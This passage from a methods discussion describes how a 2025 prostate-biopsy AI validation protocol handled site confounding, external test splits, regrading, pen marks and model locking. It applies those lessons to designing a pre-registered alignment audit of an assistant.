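*Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the prostate biopsy protocol from 2025, handles confounding by site mainly through the choice of data. During training, a sampling scheme removes the correlation between the grade and the laboratory or scanner. For testing, the protocol distinguishes three kinds of data:

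| Test data | Laboratory in training data | Scanner in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Yes | Yes |
| Partly external | No | Yes |
| Fully external | No | No |

The team applied these definitions even to individual scanners. One group of Polish biopsies was scanned on two scanners, one of which had also scanned some of the training slides. For these biopsies, the protocol uses only the other scanner's images in the main accuracy test.

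Hospitals also differ in how their pathologists grade tumors, so a model could seem to fail at a new site when only the grading standard has changed. One experienced pathologist therefore regraded a sample of slides from most of the sites. An audit of an assistant has the same problem if its answer key comes from each hospital's own reports.

To deal with pen marks, which cross-site tests can miss, the team masked the background, washed and rescanned some slides, and excluded others.

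The protocol also includes repeated scans of 287 slides on five scanners and 503 slides on two. It gives no power calculation, because the available slides fixed the sample size and the aim was to estimate performance. Under the assumptions of the invented example, including one slide per patient, a test with 287 slides would have about a 67% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of answer changes from 12% to 8%, and a test with 503 slides would have about an 89% chance.

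The team published its analysis plan in July 2024 and locked the model in August, before evaluating it on the validation data. An alignment audit should lock all three versions in the same way. Otherwise the developer could keep adjusting the preference pairs until the aligned model happened to pass.

Some measurement during training is still necessary, because training on corrective pairs can overshoot and gives no signal of when to stop. Under the protocol, the team uses only the development data to decide when to stop training, and keeps separate tuning data for judging changes to the model's design. *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* (Sildnes, Shvetsov and colleagues, 2026) provides software that can run site probes at regular intervals during training and stop when a score passes a threshold. For an assistant with a frozen encoder, the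 probes would have to use the language model's hidden layers. A probe threshold would still be a poor stopping rule, because a model can learn to ignore a signal that remains easy to detect. The developer should instead track answer changes and the image gain on development slides held out from training, and save the audit slides for the finished model.
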